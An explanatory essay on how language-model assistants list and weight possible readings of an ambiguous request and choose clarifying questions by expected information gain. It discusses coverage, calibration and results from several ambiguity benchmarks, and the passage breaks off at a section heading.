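# Calibration and Coverage of User-Intent Hypotheses Sampled from Language Models

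## How an assistant turns an ambiguous request into weighted guesses and a question

A user-intent hypothesis is a guess at what someone making a request to a computer assistant wants. Everyday requests rarely make this completely clear. Someone who types "book something for Friday" may mean a restaurant, a train or a dentist. An assistant built on a large language model (a program trained on a great deal of text to continue a passage one word fragment at a time) can have the model list several readings, give each a weight, and ask the user the question that should separate them best. Whether this works depends on the list's coverage, which is whether it contains what the user meant, and its calibration, which is whether the weights match how often each reading turns out to be true.

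A user's intent is what they want, and the wording of their request is incomplete evidence of it. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues, 2025) defines ambiguity in similar terms, calling a request ambiguous when more solutions satisfy its stated requirements than its sender would accept. The paper distinguishes this from a model's own uncertainty. A model can produce very different solutions to a clear request because the task is too hard for it or because it makes things up, so a varied list of readings doesn't by itself prove that the user was vague.

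### The procedure, on an invented request

Suppose an office worker uploads a spreadsheet and types "Clean up the customer file", and that everyone who sends this assistant those words wants one of four things, in the proportions below. The request, the intents and the numbers are invented.

| Intent | Share of users who mean it | Answer to "Should whole rows be deleted?" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A: remove duplicate rows | 0.35 | yes |
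| B: fix spelling and formatting | 0.25 | no |
| C: delete inactive customers | 0.20 | yes |
| D: remove personal details | 0.20 | no |

Intent D gets a "no" because removing phone numbers and birth dates empties some cells but leaves the rows in place. The four intents are mutually exclusive. A person who wanted both A and B would have a fifth intent, and the example includes no such people.

The assistant then works through these steps:

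1. It prompts the language model for things the request might mean. The finite list that comes back is the hypothesis set. A perfect one here would hold A, B, C and D.
2. It gives every intent on the list a weight, so that the weights add up to one. These weights are the prior: what the assistant assumes before the next question. The ideal prior is the middle column of the table, which no real assistant gets to see.
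3. It has the model propose several questions.
4. For each question and each intent, it predicts how a user with that intent would reply. The predictions make up the answer model, which statisticians call the likelihood. A prediction can be a flat yes or no, or a probability such as 0.9 for "yes".
5. It scores each question by how much the reply should reduce uncertainty about the intent.
6. It puts the question with the highest score to the user.
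7. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule. Each intent's old weight gets multiplied by the probability that the answer model assigned to the reply the user actually gave, and then all the weights get divided by their total so that they add up to one again.

If the user says "yes" to the question about rows, the weights of B and D fall to zero. The weight of A rises from 0.35 to 0.35/0.55, or about 0.64, and that of C rises from 0.20 to about 0.36. The assistant can then ask another question to distinguish duplicates from inactive customers. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a common stopping rule, which is to keep asking until the uncertainty falls below a threshold or the question budget runs out.

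Kobalczyk's group built almost exactly this loop and tried it on two tasks that show how much step 4 can vary. In a guessing game about animals, the model listed 20 candidate animals and the assistant drew five candidate questions. The same model then answered every question about every animal. In a programming task, the candidates were finished programs rather than descriptions of what the user wanted, and each question was a test case for the code. The assistant could run each candidate program on the test case, so the predicted answers contained almost no error. People are harder to predict than programs. The group acknowledges that a person may answer wrongly or reply "I don't know", but leaves this noise out of its model for simplicity.

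In practice, the list has to be finite, because an exact score would have to account for every goal the user could have and every reply the user could give. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026), which studies assistants that operate software tools, calls that calculation intractable for open-ended goals and too computationally demanding to repeat for each candidate question. A short list makes the score easy to compute, but the score then covers only what is on the list.

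### Scoring a question

The score in step 5 rests on entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. For intents with weights $p_1, p_2, \ldots$ it is

$$H(\text{intent}) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

and with the logarithm to base 2 the unit is the bit. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Entropy is zero when a single intent has all the weight, and four equally likely intents have an entropy of 2 bits. The customer file, with its slightly uneven shares, comes to 1.959 bits.

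The expected information gain (EIG) of a question is the average amount by which its answer should lower that figure:

$$\mathrm{EIG} = H(\text{intent}) - \mathbb{E}\big[H(\text{intent} \mid \text{answer})\big]$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the possible answers, weighted by their probabilities. For "Should whole rows be deleted?", we assume users always answer in line with the table. A "yes" has probability 0.35 + 0.20 = 0.55 and leaves A and C, at 0.64 and 0.36, with an entropy of 0.946 bits. A "no" has probability 0.45 and leaves B and D, at 0.56 and 0.44, with an entropy of 0.991 bits. The average remaining entropy is 0.55 × 0.946 + 0.45 × 0.991 = 0.966 bits, so the expected information gain is 1.959 − 0.966 = 0.993 bits. This is close to the maximum of one bit for a yes-or-no question. For "Do you want personal details taken out?", only the fifth of users who mean D answer "yes",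 and the expected gain is 0.722 bits.

Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, derived the measure from Claude Shannon's work on communication. He used it to compare scientific experiments by how much each should add to what the experimenter already knows, which the prior represents. Statisticians developed the idea into the field of Bayesian experimental design. According to *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026), the field is distinctive because the experimenter writes down both a prior and a likelihood and can therefore evaluate an experiment before collecting any data. An assistant treats a question as the experiment and the user's reply as the outcome.

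Lindley had in mind experiments meant to gain knowledge rather than to reach a decision, which doesn't fit an assistant so well because it usually has to do something with the file in the end. If it confuses A with C, a business could lose its dormant accounts, while confusing A with B leaves some spelling mistakes and removes a few duplicates that nobody needs. EIG treats both confusions alike if their probabilities are alike, so Nguyen-Hien and colleagues instead score questions by their expected effect on the final result.

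There is a second way to write the same quantity:

$$\mathrm{EIG} = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}\big[H(\text{answer} \mid \text{intent})\big]$$

Here the average runs over intents. The first term measures how unsure the assistant is about the answer, and the second measures how unsure it would still be if it knew the intent. The two forms agree because the joint uncertainty about intent and answer can be calculated in either order, so $H(\text{intent}) + \mathbb{E}[H(\text{answer} \mid \text{intent})]$ equals $H(\text{answer}) + \mathbb{E}[H(\text{intent} \mid \text{answer})]$. Rearranging this equation turns one formula into the other.

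When each intent fixes the answer with certainty, the second term is zero and the score is just the entropy of the answer. For the question about rows, that is the entropy of a 0.55 to 0.45 split, again 0.993 bits. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) report in *BED-LLM* that earlier systems which chose questions in this way generally scored them by answer entropy alone. They advise against this shortcut, using the example of an assistant trying to guess a famous person. "Is this person European?" has an answer entropy of 0.97 bits, of which 0.17 would remain once the person was known, so it scores 0.80. "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" has an answer entropy of 0.89 bits, of which 0.88 would remain, so it scores only 0.01, although the shortcut would rate the two questions almost equally.

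The same thing can happen with the customer file. "Do you need it today?" might split users evenly, so its answer would carry a full bit of entropy. But if people with all four intents are equally likely to be in a hurry, the answer gives no information about what they want. Milder noise also lowers the score. If one user in ten gives the wrong reply to the question about rows, whatever their intent, the answer entropy barely changes (0.995 bits), but 0.469 bits of it are now noise, so the score drops from 0.993 to 0.526.

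The algebra that makes the two forms equal assumes that all four terms come from one consistent set of probabilities, which a language model doesn't automatically supply. An assistant can have the model generate an intent and then the answer a user with that intent would give, or generate a likely answer and then an intent that fits it. Choudhury and colleagues note that these two orders generally imply different joint probabilities. They favour starting from the intent when intents are complicated and answers are simple. The assistant then needs only samples of the intents, and needs actual probabilities only for the answers, where a model's numbers are easier to obtain and probably more meaningful. That seems right for the customer file, where it is easier for a model to give a probability for "yes" than for every possible description of what a person might mean by "clean up".

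If all the intents on the list have equal weight and answers are certain, the best yes-or-no question divides the list in half. Questions with more possible answers can provide more information. The assistant could even read out the whole list and have the user pick, which for the customer file would provide all 1.959 bits at once. That is reasonable with four intents but tedious with twenty. Kobalczyk and colleagues prefer questions with few answers that still divide the list evenly, as a compromise between information and the user's effort.

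### Where the list and its weights come from

The list of candidates was not a major concern in the first systems that combined this arithmetic with language models. *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning* (Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis, 2023) gave its assistant ten shop products, one of which was the simulated customer's target, and weighted them equally. The language model supplied only the questions and a yes-or-no judgement of whether an answer fitted a product. *CLARINET* (Chi, Lin and colleagues, 2024) took its candidates and weights from a search program over a database of 1,877 books. A model trained to ask useful questions ranked the right book first 17% more often, in relative terms, than selecting questions by EIG did.

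Nobody has a list of everything that "Clean up the customer file" might mean, so the language model has to write one. It can do so in more than one way, because the same prompt yields different texts on different runs. The model normally picks each word fragment at random, in proportion to the probabilities it has computed. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which aims to get more varied jokes, stories and answers from models, distinguishes three kinds of prompt, and the same division applies directly to intents.

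The assistant can ask for a single intent in each of many independent conversations and use each intent's frequency as its weight. If 60 of 100 conversations return intent A, removing duplicate rows, then A gets a weight of 0.60. Together, these frequencies form the sampled distribution. Before counting, a person or program has to decide that "drop repeated entries" and "remove duplicate rows" are the same intent, since otherwise the count splits between the two wordings.

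The assistant can instead ask the model for a list, with a prompt such as "Give five things this user might want." The model writes each item with the earlier ones in its context, so outright repeats are less likely than across separate runs. The list comes without weights, so the assistant has to add them, and it usually weights every item equally. The result then depends on how finely the model divides the possibilities. If the list has separate entries for "remove duplicate rows" and "merge customers who appear twice" but only one for formatting, duplicates get twice the weight of formatting.

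Or it can request a list with a probability beside each item. The probabilities the model writes form the stated, or verbalized, distribution. In their general-purpose prompt, Zhang and colleagues request five responses, each with its text and a numeric probability.

| What the assistant requests | Model calls for 20 candidates, at up to 5 per list | Where the weights come from |
| --- | --- | --- |
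| One intent per conversation | 20 | How often each intent comes up |
| A list of intents | 4 | Added afterwards, usually equal |
| A list with probabilities | 4 | Written by the model |

Lists take less compute, but Zhang's group noticed that quality falls when a single call has to produce too many items, so they spread the work over several calls.

The wording of the prompt also matters. In the animal game, Kobalczyk's group asked GPT-3.5-turbo either for a list of animals or for a "diverse, and representative" set. They scored both lists against the same 330 questions, treating a higher average information score as a sign of a more varied list. The extra words raised the average from 0.46 to 0.57 with ten animals, but only from 0.58 to 0.60 with thirty. They therefore helped mainly with short lists, which an assistant would use when it has to respond quickly.

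An assistant could also weight each intent by the probability the language model assigns to the text describing it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues warn that these probabilities depend on features unrelated to meaning, such as typos and text length. They instead have a model score how well each intent fits the conversation, and use those scores as weights.

These methods need not agree with each other, and none of them uses data from users. A hundred runs give a fairly good estimate of how often a model writes "remove duplicate rows", but more runs won't bring that frequency any closer to the share of people who want duplicate rows removed. Kobalczyk and colleagues make this point about the score itself, since the true information gain depends on the user's own distribution over solutions, which is unknown, and the model's distribution may be a poor substitute. They use equal weights to avoid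 relying on either distribution. For the customer file, equal weights would do little harm, since the question about rows would score 1 bit instead of 0.993. They would do more harm where one intent is much more common than the rest.

### Two ways for the list to fail

Suppose a user means C and wants the inactive customers removed, but the model's list contains only A, B and D. Their weights are in the correct proportion of 35 to 25 to 20, which is the best possible for that list. The assistant asks whether to delete whole rows, and the user truthfully answers "yes". A is the only listed intent that fits, so its weight rises to 1. The assistant then removes the duplicates and reports that it has finished. Of all the users who answer "yes" to that question, 36% mean C.

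Now suppose the list includes all four intents but gives A to D weights of 0.60, 0.25, 0.05 and 0.10. After the same "yes", A's weight rises to 0.92 and C's to 0.08, but the correct weights are 0.64 and 0.36. An assistant that acts as soon as one intent passes 0.9 will again remove the duplicates and leave the inactive customers in place.

The user gets the same wrong result in both cases, but the assistant can correct its guess with one more question only if C is on the list. Even if C has a weight of just 0.08, a "no" to "Are the rows you want deleted duplicates?" moves all the weight to C. Bayes' rule cannot give weight to an intent that was never on the list, because it only multiplies existing weights. If C is missing, all the weight is on A, so the remaining entropy is zero, every further question about the intent scores zero bits, and the assistant has no reason to ask one. If it asked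 anyway and the user answered "no", no listed intent would fit the replies, and the assistant would have to get a new list from the model.

The remedies also differ. More accurate weights for A, B and D would not have added C to the list. A longer list might have included C, but it would not have corrected a weight of 0.05 that should have been 0.20. Showing the model the list when it writes questions doesn't help with the missing intent either, because A, B and D give it no particular reason to ask about inactive customers. Choudhury and colleagues show the model such a list in guessing games and prompt it for questions that divide the candidates into roughly balanced groups. They note the risk that the questions become too closely fitted to those candidates.

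## Coverage: whether the true intent is on the list

For one user with one request, coverage has only two possible values, because the hypothesis set either contains what that user meant or it doesn't. Across everyone who sends the same words, it becomes a proportion. The list A, B and D for "Clean up the customer file" covers the 80% of users who mean one of those three things, and the 20% who mean C are its missing mass. If $\pi_i$ is the share of users who mean intent $i$, and $L$ is the list, then

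$$\text{coverage}(L) = \sum_{i \in L} \pi_i = 1 - \text{missing mass}$$

Average coverage is the mean of this figure over all requests an assistant receives, weighted by how often each request occurs. It is the fraction of conversations in which the true intent is on the list before the assistant asks anything.

Calculating coverage requires the shares $\pi_i$, which researchers rarely have, so they tend to measure recall instead. Annotators write down the readings that a request allows, and recall is the fraction of these that the model's list contains. Recall counts every reading equally. The lists A, B, D and B, C, D both have a recall of 3/4, but the second covers only 65% of users because it leaves out the most common intent. Each list omits one reading, so neither would count toward full coverage, a stricter measure defined as the percentage of requests for which the list contains every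 annotated reading.

Validity and distinctness are easy to confuse with coverage. Validity is the fraction of entries that someone sending the request could plausibly mean, and distinctness is the fraction that don't repeat an earlier entry in other words. Suppose a model offers five readings of the customer request: "remove duplicate rows", "drop repeated entries", "fix spelling and formatting", "remove personal details" and "translate the file into French". Four of the five are valid if nobody wants a translation, and four are distinct because the second only rephrases the first. The list covers three of the four real intents. A list with only "remove duplicate rows" would score 100% on both validity and distinctness but miss what 65% of users want.

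### How many samples a rare intent needs

Suppose an assistant asks the model for one intent in each of $n$ independent conversations, and the model produces a particular intent with probability $p$ each time. A single conversation misses that intent with probability $1-p$. All $n$ conversations miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance that it appears at least once is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

| Probability of the intent in one sample | 5 samples | 15 samples | 50 samples | 200 samples |
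| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 5% | 14% | 39% | 87% |
| 0.05 | 23% | 54% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 0.20 | 67% | 96% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

When $np$ is small, the chance is roughly $np$, so an intent with a probability of one in a thousand needs on the order of a thousand samples.

The $p$ in this formula is the model's probability of producing the intent, which can be far from the share of users who want it. In the second failure described earlier, 20% of users meant C but the model gave it a weight of 0.05. If the model also produces C in 5% of conversations, 15 samples include it only 54% of the time, when a model that matched the users would have included it 96% of the time. Writing $q_i$ for the model's probability of producing intent $i$, the average coverage of a list made from $n$ samples is

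$$\sum_i \pi_i\left(1-(1-q_i)^n\right)$$

When the model gives intents A to D probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.05 and 0.10, five samples cover 66% of users on average and 15 samples cover 86%. If the model's probabilities matched the users' shares, these figures would be 77% and 98%. With the original probabilities, five samples include all four intents only 4.5% of the time.

*Rethinking Structured Generation* (Rahman and Pokharel, 2026) applies the same formula to an easier question, the chance that at least one of $k$ candidates is valid, so its $p$ is the total probability of all valid outputs. In the customer file example, a model that only produces A to D meets this criterion with a single sample, but a list containing only A doesn't help a user who means C, even though A is valid.

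### Why a concentrated sampler covers slowly

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HypoSpace*, work out what happens when a model puts most of its probability on a few answers. Let there be $M$ valid hypotheses, and let a small group of $K$ of them have total probability $\alpha$. However many samples the model produces, this group can contribute at most $K$ distinct hypotheses. Each hypothesis outside the group appears at least once with a probability of at most $np$, because the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts can't exceed the sum of the chances for each attempt. Adding these up gives

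$$\mathbb{E}[\text{distinct hypotheses found}] \le K + n(1-\alpha)$$

If a request has fifty plausible readings and the model gives three of them 97% of its probability, 20 samples will contain at most 3.6 distinct readings on average, and 200 samples will contain at most nine, even if every sample is valid. Sampling will never produce a hypothesis that has zero probability under the prompt and settings.

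Chen and colleagues point out that the argument applies to any concentrated sampler, so whether it matters for language models depends on how concentrated their samples are. (Preference tuning, discussed below, is one suspected cause of the concentration.) To find out how concentrated they are, the group built a benchmark from puzzles for which a program can list every correct answer. Depending on the puzzle, the model proposes causal networks that fit the results of interventions on single variables, reconstructs stacks of blocks from a top view, or writes logical expressions that relate two parents' traits to their offspring's.

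A program then checks each proposal. The validity score is the share of proposals that fit the observations. The uniqueness score is the share of all proposals, correct or not, that don't repeat an earlier one. Recovery is recall against the complete list of correct answers, calculated as the number of distinct correct proposals divided by the number of correct answers. In the main experiments, the model made as many proposals as there were correct answers. The table gives selected results as validity / uniqueness / recovery, in percent.

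| Puzzle | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Causal networks, six variables | 100 / 99 / 99 | 100 / 99 / 99 | 73 / 23 / 7 |
| Causal networks, 160 correct answers | 100 / 71 / 71 | 100 / 72 / 72 | not run |
| Blocks, 27 correct answers | 100 / 99 / 99 | 100 / 95 / 95 | 19 / 58 / 14 |
| Blocks, 125 correct answers | 100 / 75 / 75 | 100 / 65 / 65 | not run |
| Logical expressions, hardest level | 65 / 50 / 48 | 52 / 49 / 47 | 68 / 21 / 14 |

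On the two larger puzzles, every proposal from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro was correct, but the models missed between a quarter and a third of the answers because they repeated proposals. On the logical expressions, the stronger models also made invalid proposals, so Chen and colleagues don't attribute all the missed answers there to mode collapse, in which a model's outputs concentrate on a few typical ones.

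These results support the theory less strongly than they first appear to. The bound assumes independent samples, and the paper describes the samples as independent, but it also says that the model's earlier proposals were added to the prompt in the puzzles. Independent sampling could hardly have produced the near-perfect scores. Even a sampler that gave all 160 causal networks equal probability would find only about 63% of them in 160 independent attempts, because it would repeat some by chance, and GPT-5 found 71%. The experiment therefore measures how well a model extends a list in its prompt, and it shows that models fail by repeating entries already on that list. Independent sampling from the same models might well do worse.

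Generating more proposals didn't reliably help. When Chen's group tripled the number of proposals on the hardest logical expressions, recovery rose from 23.8% to 25.6% for Claude Opus 4, but fell from 14.0% to 12.6% for GPT-4o and by about ten points, to 37.3%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A longer run can't lose an answer it has already found, so the drops must come from differences between runs, but tripling the proposals should still have produced a clear rise. Changing the temperature, which controls how often a model picks less probable words, made no consistent difference either.

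The models also tended to miss the more complex answers. In a separate comparison on logical expressions, GPT-5 recovered 61% of the correct answers with at most three operators, but none of the seven models recovered any of the longer ones. Asking for each level of complexity in turn raised total recovery for four of the seven. Grok-4 found 17% of the longer expressions this way, while DeepSeek-R1's total recovery fell from 25.6% to 6.4%. The method divided its budget according to how many correct answers each level had, which an assistant facing a user wouldn't know. Still, the results suggest that asking separately for unusual or elaborate intents may help more than repeating the same question. It is unknown whether this carries over from puzzles to user requests, and the models tested were from 2024 and 2025.

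### Estimating what the model has not yet produced

For a real request, no program can list all the intents, so an assistant has to judge from the samples themselves whether it has seen enough. The standard tool is the Good-Turing estimate, named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing. Count the intents that appeared exactly once, which statisticians call singletons, and divide by the number of samples:

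$$\widehat{\text{missing mass}} = \frac{\text{singletons}}{n}$$

If 12 intents each appear exactly once in 100 conversations, the estimated chance that the next conversation contains a new intent is about 12%.

An intent with probability $q$ is absent from $n$ samples with probability $(1-q)^n$, so the expected missing mass is $\sum q(1-q)^n$. It appears exactly once with probability $nq(1-q)^{n-1}$, so the expected number of singletons divided by $n$ is $\sum q(1-q)^{n-1}$. The two sums differ by a factor of $1-q$ in each term, which is close to 1 for the rare intents that matter here. On average, the number of singletons divided by $n$ slightly overestimates the missing mass, by less than $1/n$.

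The semantic alphabet size of a request is the number of distinct intents the model could produce for it. A simple estimate divides the number of intents seen so far by the estimated share of probability they cover. If five samples return A three times and B and D once each, two of the five samples are intents seen only once, so the estimated coverage is 60% and the estimated number of intents is 3/0.6 = 5. This estimate fails when all five samples differ, because the estimated coverage is then zero. A correction that ecologists use for unseen species avoids the division by zero. With $f_1$ intents seen once and $f_2$ seen twice, it adds $f_1(f_1-1)/(2(f_2+1))$ to the number seen. It gives four intents in the first case and 15 when all five samples differ. I would use estimates that vary this much on five samples only as a rough guide to whether to continue sampling.

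Counting two wordings of one intent separately would create false singletons and make all of these estimates too high. The estimates also need independent samples. When the model writes the whole list in a single answer, nearly every entry is a singleton, so the formula would give a missing mass near 100%.

Many independent samples can still yield few distinct hypotheses. Choudhury and colleagues found that a model's own distribution over hypotheses is usually concentrated on a few possibilities, even with careful prompts and a high temperature. In their appendix, 200 requests for a famous person known for the arts returned only six names, which appeared 93, 44, 37, 10, 8 and 8 times. No name appeared exactly once, so the Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass is zero, and both estimates of the alphabet size are six.

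The estimate of zero may be about right for what the model would say next. If all other artists together had a probability of 1.5%, 200 samples would still have about a 5% chance of missing every one of them, so their combined probability is probably small. But zero is clearly too low for whom a player might have in mind in a guessing game, because countless painters, writers, musicians and actors fit the description. The formula estimates the missing mass under the model's distribution, while the assistant's success depends on the missing mass under the users' distribution. In the customer file example, with the model's probabilities from before, a list without C has a missing mass of 0.05 under the model's distribution and 0.20 under the users'. The estimate is lowest when the model concentrates its probability on a few answers, which is also when the list is likely to cover users' intents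 poorly.

The same arithmetic would be useful with data from people. If a company recorded what 200 people who sent the same request turned out to want, and 12 of them wanted something that nobody else in the group did, it could expect roughly 6% of later senders to want something not yet on record. Choudhury and colleagues work without such records and try to widen the model's list by sampling at a high temperature and requesting candidates in batches, with earlier batches in the prompt so that the model has to produce different ones. They then remove duplicates and weight the remaining candidates equally.

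### Recall on requests with annotated readings

The closest thing to a direct measurement of coverage uses datasets in which annotators recorded several readings of each request. In many of these datasets, the requests are questions to a database that a system must translate into SQL, the standard language for database queries. A program can then check a reading by running its query and comparing the result with the annotated one.

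*Disambiguate First Parse Later* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) uses two such datasets. AmbiQT makes questions about databases ambiguous, for instance by giving a database two columns whose names both fit a word in the question. Each question has two annotated readings. Ambrosia contains questions written by people, with two or three readings each. In "Show screenwriters and editors on a work-for-hire", for example, "on a work-for-hire" may apply to both professions or only to editors.

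Saparina and Lapata first asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to list every distinct reading of a question, and a second model turned each reading into SQL. The list included at least one annotated reading for about 82% of the questions in both AmbiQT and Ambrosia, but it included all of them for only 26.0% of the AmbiQT questions and 16.9% of the Ambrosia questions. Saparina and Lapata call the readings that the model produces on its own default interpretations. When the model checked its own list, it deleted valid readings, and the share of AmbiQT questions with every annotated reading listed fell to 13.9%.

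They trained a second model to supply the interpretations that the first one leaves out. For its training examples, they generated the default interpretations, translated them into SQL and ran the queries. The target output was any annotated interpretation whose result none of the queries produced, or a sentence stating that the list was complete if nothing was missing. After training on about 5,000 examples made in the style of AmbiQT, this infilling model raised full coverage on AmbiQT from 26.0% to 53.2%. On Ambrosia, which has other kinds of ambiguity, full coverage rose only from 16.9% to 18.8%. The model apparently learned which interpretations tend to be missing for one type of question more than how to notice gaps in general.

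The Ambrosia figures also understate how many readings the models found. When Saparina and Lapata gave the translator the annotators' own interpretations, which are complete by definition, full coverage was only 49.0%. More than half the questions failed because the translator did not turn a clear sentence into a matching query.

Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, instead trained a single model to write up to five readings, each with its answer. They used reinforcement learning, rewarding recall on ambiguous requests. On clear requests they rewarded precision, the share of listed answers that match an annotated one, to discourage the model from inventing extra readings. Besides the two database datasets, they tested on Abg-CoQA, which has questions about a passage of text, such as "What is his name?" when the passage mentions both a husband and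 a son. For Abg-CoQA, a language model judged whether the answers matched. The table shows recall / full coverage on the ambiguous questions, in percent.

| Dataset | Qwen3 4B, prompted | Qwen3 235B, prompted (better version) | Qwen3 4B, trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abg-CoQA | 62.3 / 45.5 | 66.2 / 50.4 | 78.1 / 61.0 |
| Ambrosia | 22.5 / 3.8 | 46.2 / 18.3 | 82.4 / 74.1 |
| AmbiQT (trained on Ambrosia) | 20.5 / 9.3 | 60.5 / 38.2 | 66.9 / 49.1 |

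After training, a model with four billion parameters beat one about sixty times its size. The AmbiQT row is the most informative because that dataset was not used in training, yet the trained model's full coverage on it was 49.1%, up from 9.3% before training. Ordinary fine-tuning on the annotated outputs reached only 9.1% there. Some of the improvement must come from better SQL, since the small model also failed on most of the unambiguous Ambrosia questions before training.

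Large commercial models did no better than the prompted Qwen model on Ambrosia. The March 2026 version of GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, had a recall of 50.3% and a full coverage of 16.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored slightly lower. SQL errors probably explain only part of the low coverage. On Ambrosia's unambiguous questions, GPT-5.4 found the right query 82% of the time. The ambiguous questions have an average of 2.3 readings each, so if the model had listed every reading and translated each with the same reliability, it would have fully covered very roughly 64% of these questions. Ambiguous questions may be harder to translate, but the gap between 64% and 16% is large enough that the model very likely left out readings.

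Training for recall also has a drawback. On Abg-CoQA's unambiguous questions, only 41% of the trained model's answers were correct, about the same as before training, because it kept offering alternatives when a question had only one answer. The balance between coverage and precision depends heavily on the training data. Saparina and Lapata had repeated the ambiguous examples until they outnumbered the clear ones three to one. Without this repetition, full coverage on Abg-CoQA's ambiguous questions dropped from 61.0% to 15.5%, and precision on the same questions rose from 53.5% to 81.3%. If an assistant asks a clarifying question, an extra reading usually does less harm than a missing one, since the user's answer can rule out the extra reading.

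The paper also tests repeated sampling directly, by having the untrained Qwen3 4B answer each question with no mention of ambiguity in the prompt. On Abg-CoQA, recall was 35.0% with one answer, 41.9% with five independent answers and 43.8% with ten. On Ambrosia, recall rose from 21.2% with one answer to 24.2% with five and stayed there with ten, and no question reached full coverage. These small gains fit the slow growth that Chen and colleagues derive for concentrated samplers. The sampling settings may have contributed, because at each step the model could choose only among the 20 most probable word fragments, and only from the group that made up the top 80% of the probability. It could not produce any reading that depended on a rarer fragment.

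When Saparina and Lapata asked the same model to reason about possible readings and then list several answers, recall on Abg-CoQA was 58.5%. Without the instruction to reason first, recall fell to 41.5%, almost exactly that of five independent samples. So reasoning about the ambiguity seems to have helped more than the list format did. They didn't try independent samples with a prompt that asks for reasoning about ambiguity, which would have separated the two effects more cleanly.

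I would not rely on the coverage figures in Rahman and Pokharel's October 2026 study. They generated five candidates per request with LLaMA-2-13B, turned each candidate into a graph of its parts and trained a network to choose among them. They report that the reference output was among the five candidates for 81.6% of requests on nvBench, a dataset of requests for charts, and for 86.5% on Spider, a database dataset. But the same table gives 71.4% and 74.3% on nvBench for two simpler ways of ranking what is supposedly the same set of five, and ranking can't change whether the reference is in the set. The figures for the second of these methods also appear unchanged in another table as the results of Rahman and Pokharel's own method with three candidates.

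Rahman and Pokharel's Spider results have a further limitation, because they count an alternative query as valid if it returns the same result as the reference. Two such queries do the same thing in different code, so finding both doesn't add a second intent to the list. They also attribute 28.4% of their failures to elements missing from the candidates, and better selection can't fix those failures.

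### Whether the annotators' lists are complete

Recall is only as reliable as the list of readings it is measured against, and the two database datasets define a complete list differently. If someone asks for "the rating of each hotel" and the database has both official stars and guest scores, the person may want the stars, the guest scores or both. Ambrosia can include "both" as a third reading of vague questions like this, while AmbiQT always lists only two readings in similar cases. A model that offers "both" can therefore gain recall on Ambrosia and lose precision on AmbiQT.

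Other collections suggest that short lists are partly a result of how researchers build the datasets. Abg-CoQA's ambiguous questions have 2.2 annotated answers on average and never more than four. But in AmbigQA, a set of general knowledge questions with no accompanying passage, about 7% of questions have more than five readings, and one has 41. Saparina and Lapata's limit of five would make full coverage impossible for the questions with more than five readings. They expect a passage or database to restrict the plausible readings, which is reasonable for their tasks. A request like "Clean up the customer file" is less restricted, because what the person wants depends on their plans for the file as well as its contents.

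Rahman and Pokharel attribute 19.3% of their system's failures to correct outputs that the annotations didn't include. When they accepted any output they had identified as valid, their method's score on nvBench rose from 58.9% to 68.4%. But they looked for valid outputs only among candidates that a model had generated, so their procedure couldn't add a reading to the list of correct answers if the model hadn't generated it.

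Incomplete annotations make measured precision too low, because some of the readings counted as invented are real. The effect on recall depends on which readings the annotators and models each miss. If they tend to miss the same unusual ones, measured recall will be too high. This seems likely to me, since both tend toward the obvious interpretation. None of the scores weights a reading by how many people mean it. A model that lists two of three annotated readings has a recall of 67% whether the one it omits is what one user in a hundred wants or one in three.

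## Calibration: what it means to weight intents sensibly

The weights on a hypothesis set should reflect how common each intent is among users, which recall doesn't measure. Calibration is the standard for judging these weights. When a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. Likewise, an intent with a weight of 0.35 should be the true one about 35% of the time. With intents, though, someone first has to decide which users to count.

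### Whose intents the weights should match

The shares in the customer-file example describe everyone who sends the assistant "Clean up the customer file". Suppose, again with an invented number, that one sender in ten is a privacy officer, whose job is to make sure the company handles personal data lawfully.

| Intent | All senders | Privacy officers (10%) | Everyone else (90%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
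| A: remove duplicate rows | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.383 |
| B: fix spelling and formatting | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.272 |
| C: delete inactive customers | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.200 |
| D: remove personal details | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.144 |

An assistant that sees only the request should use the first column of numbers. If the user's account also shows the job title "privacy officer", it should use the second, where removing personal details is by far the most likely intent instead of one of the least likely. The right weights are therefore the frequencies of each intent among users who look the same to the assistant, and they change whenever it learns something about the user. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Whose face is on the ten-dollar bill?", where the American bill is a more likely reading than the Canadian or Australian one. Presumably that holds across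 all users who ask the question in English, but not among those in Toronto.

Researchers who have no record of what users wanted often ask annotators instead. But the share of annotators who choose a reading can differ from the share of users who mean it. If 100 annotators each correctly pick the most likely meaning of "Clean up the customer file", all 100 pick A, although only 35% of users mean it. Asking annotators for probabilities avoids this problem, but their estimates are only as good as their knowledge of the users.

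Text can also supply a reference distribution. *Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) uses annotators' disagreement for some datasets, but for questions with several valid answers, it counts how often each answer appears with the question's keywords in sources such as Wikipedia. These counts don't depend on any model's predictions, but they measure what people write about, which may have little to do with what they ask an assistant to do.

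Records of real use come closer. *ProAgentBench* (2026) sorts 7,222 uses of a language model by what the person wanted. Information lookup accounts for 35.1% of them, data analysis for 9.2% and document editing for 3.3%. But these categories are too broad to weight the readings of a single request. All four intents for the customer file could fall under data analysis or document editing.

### Why one user is not enough

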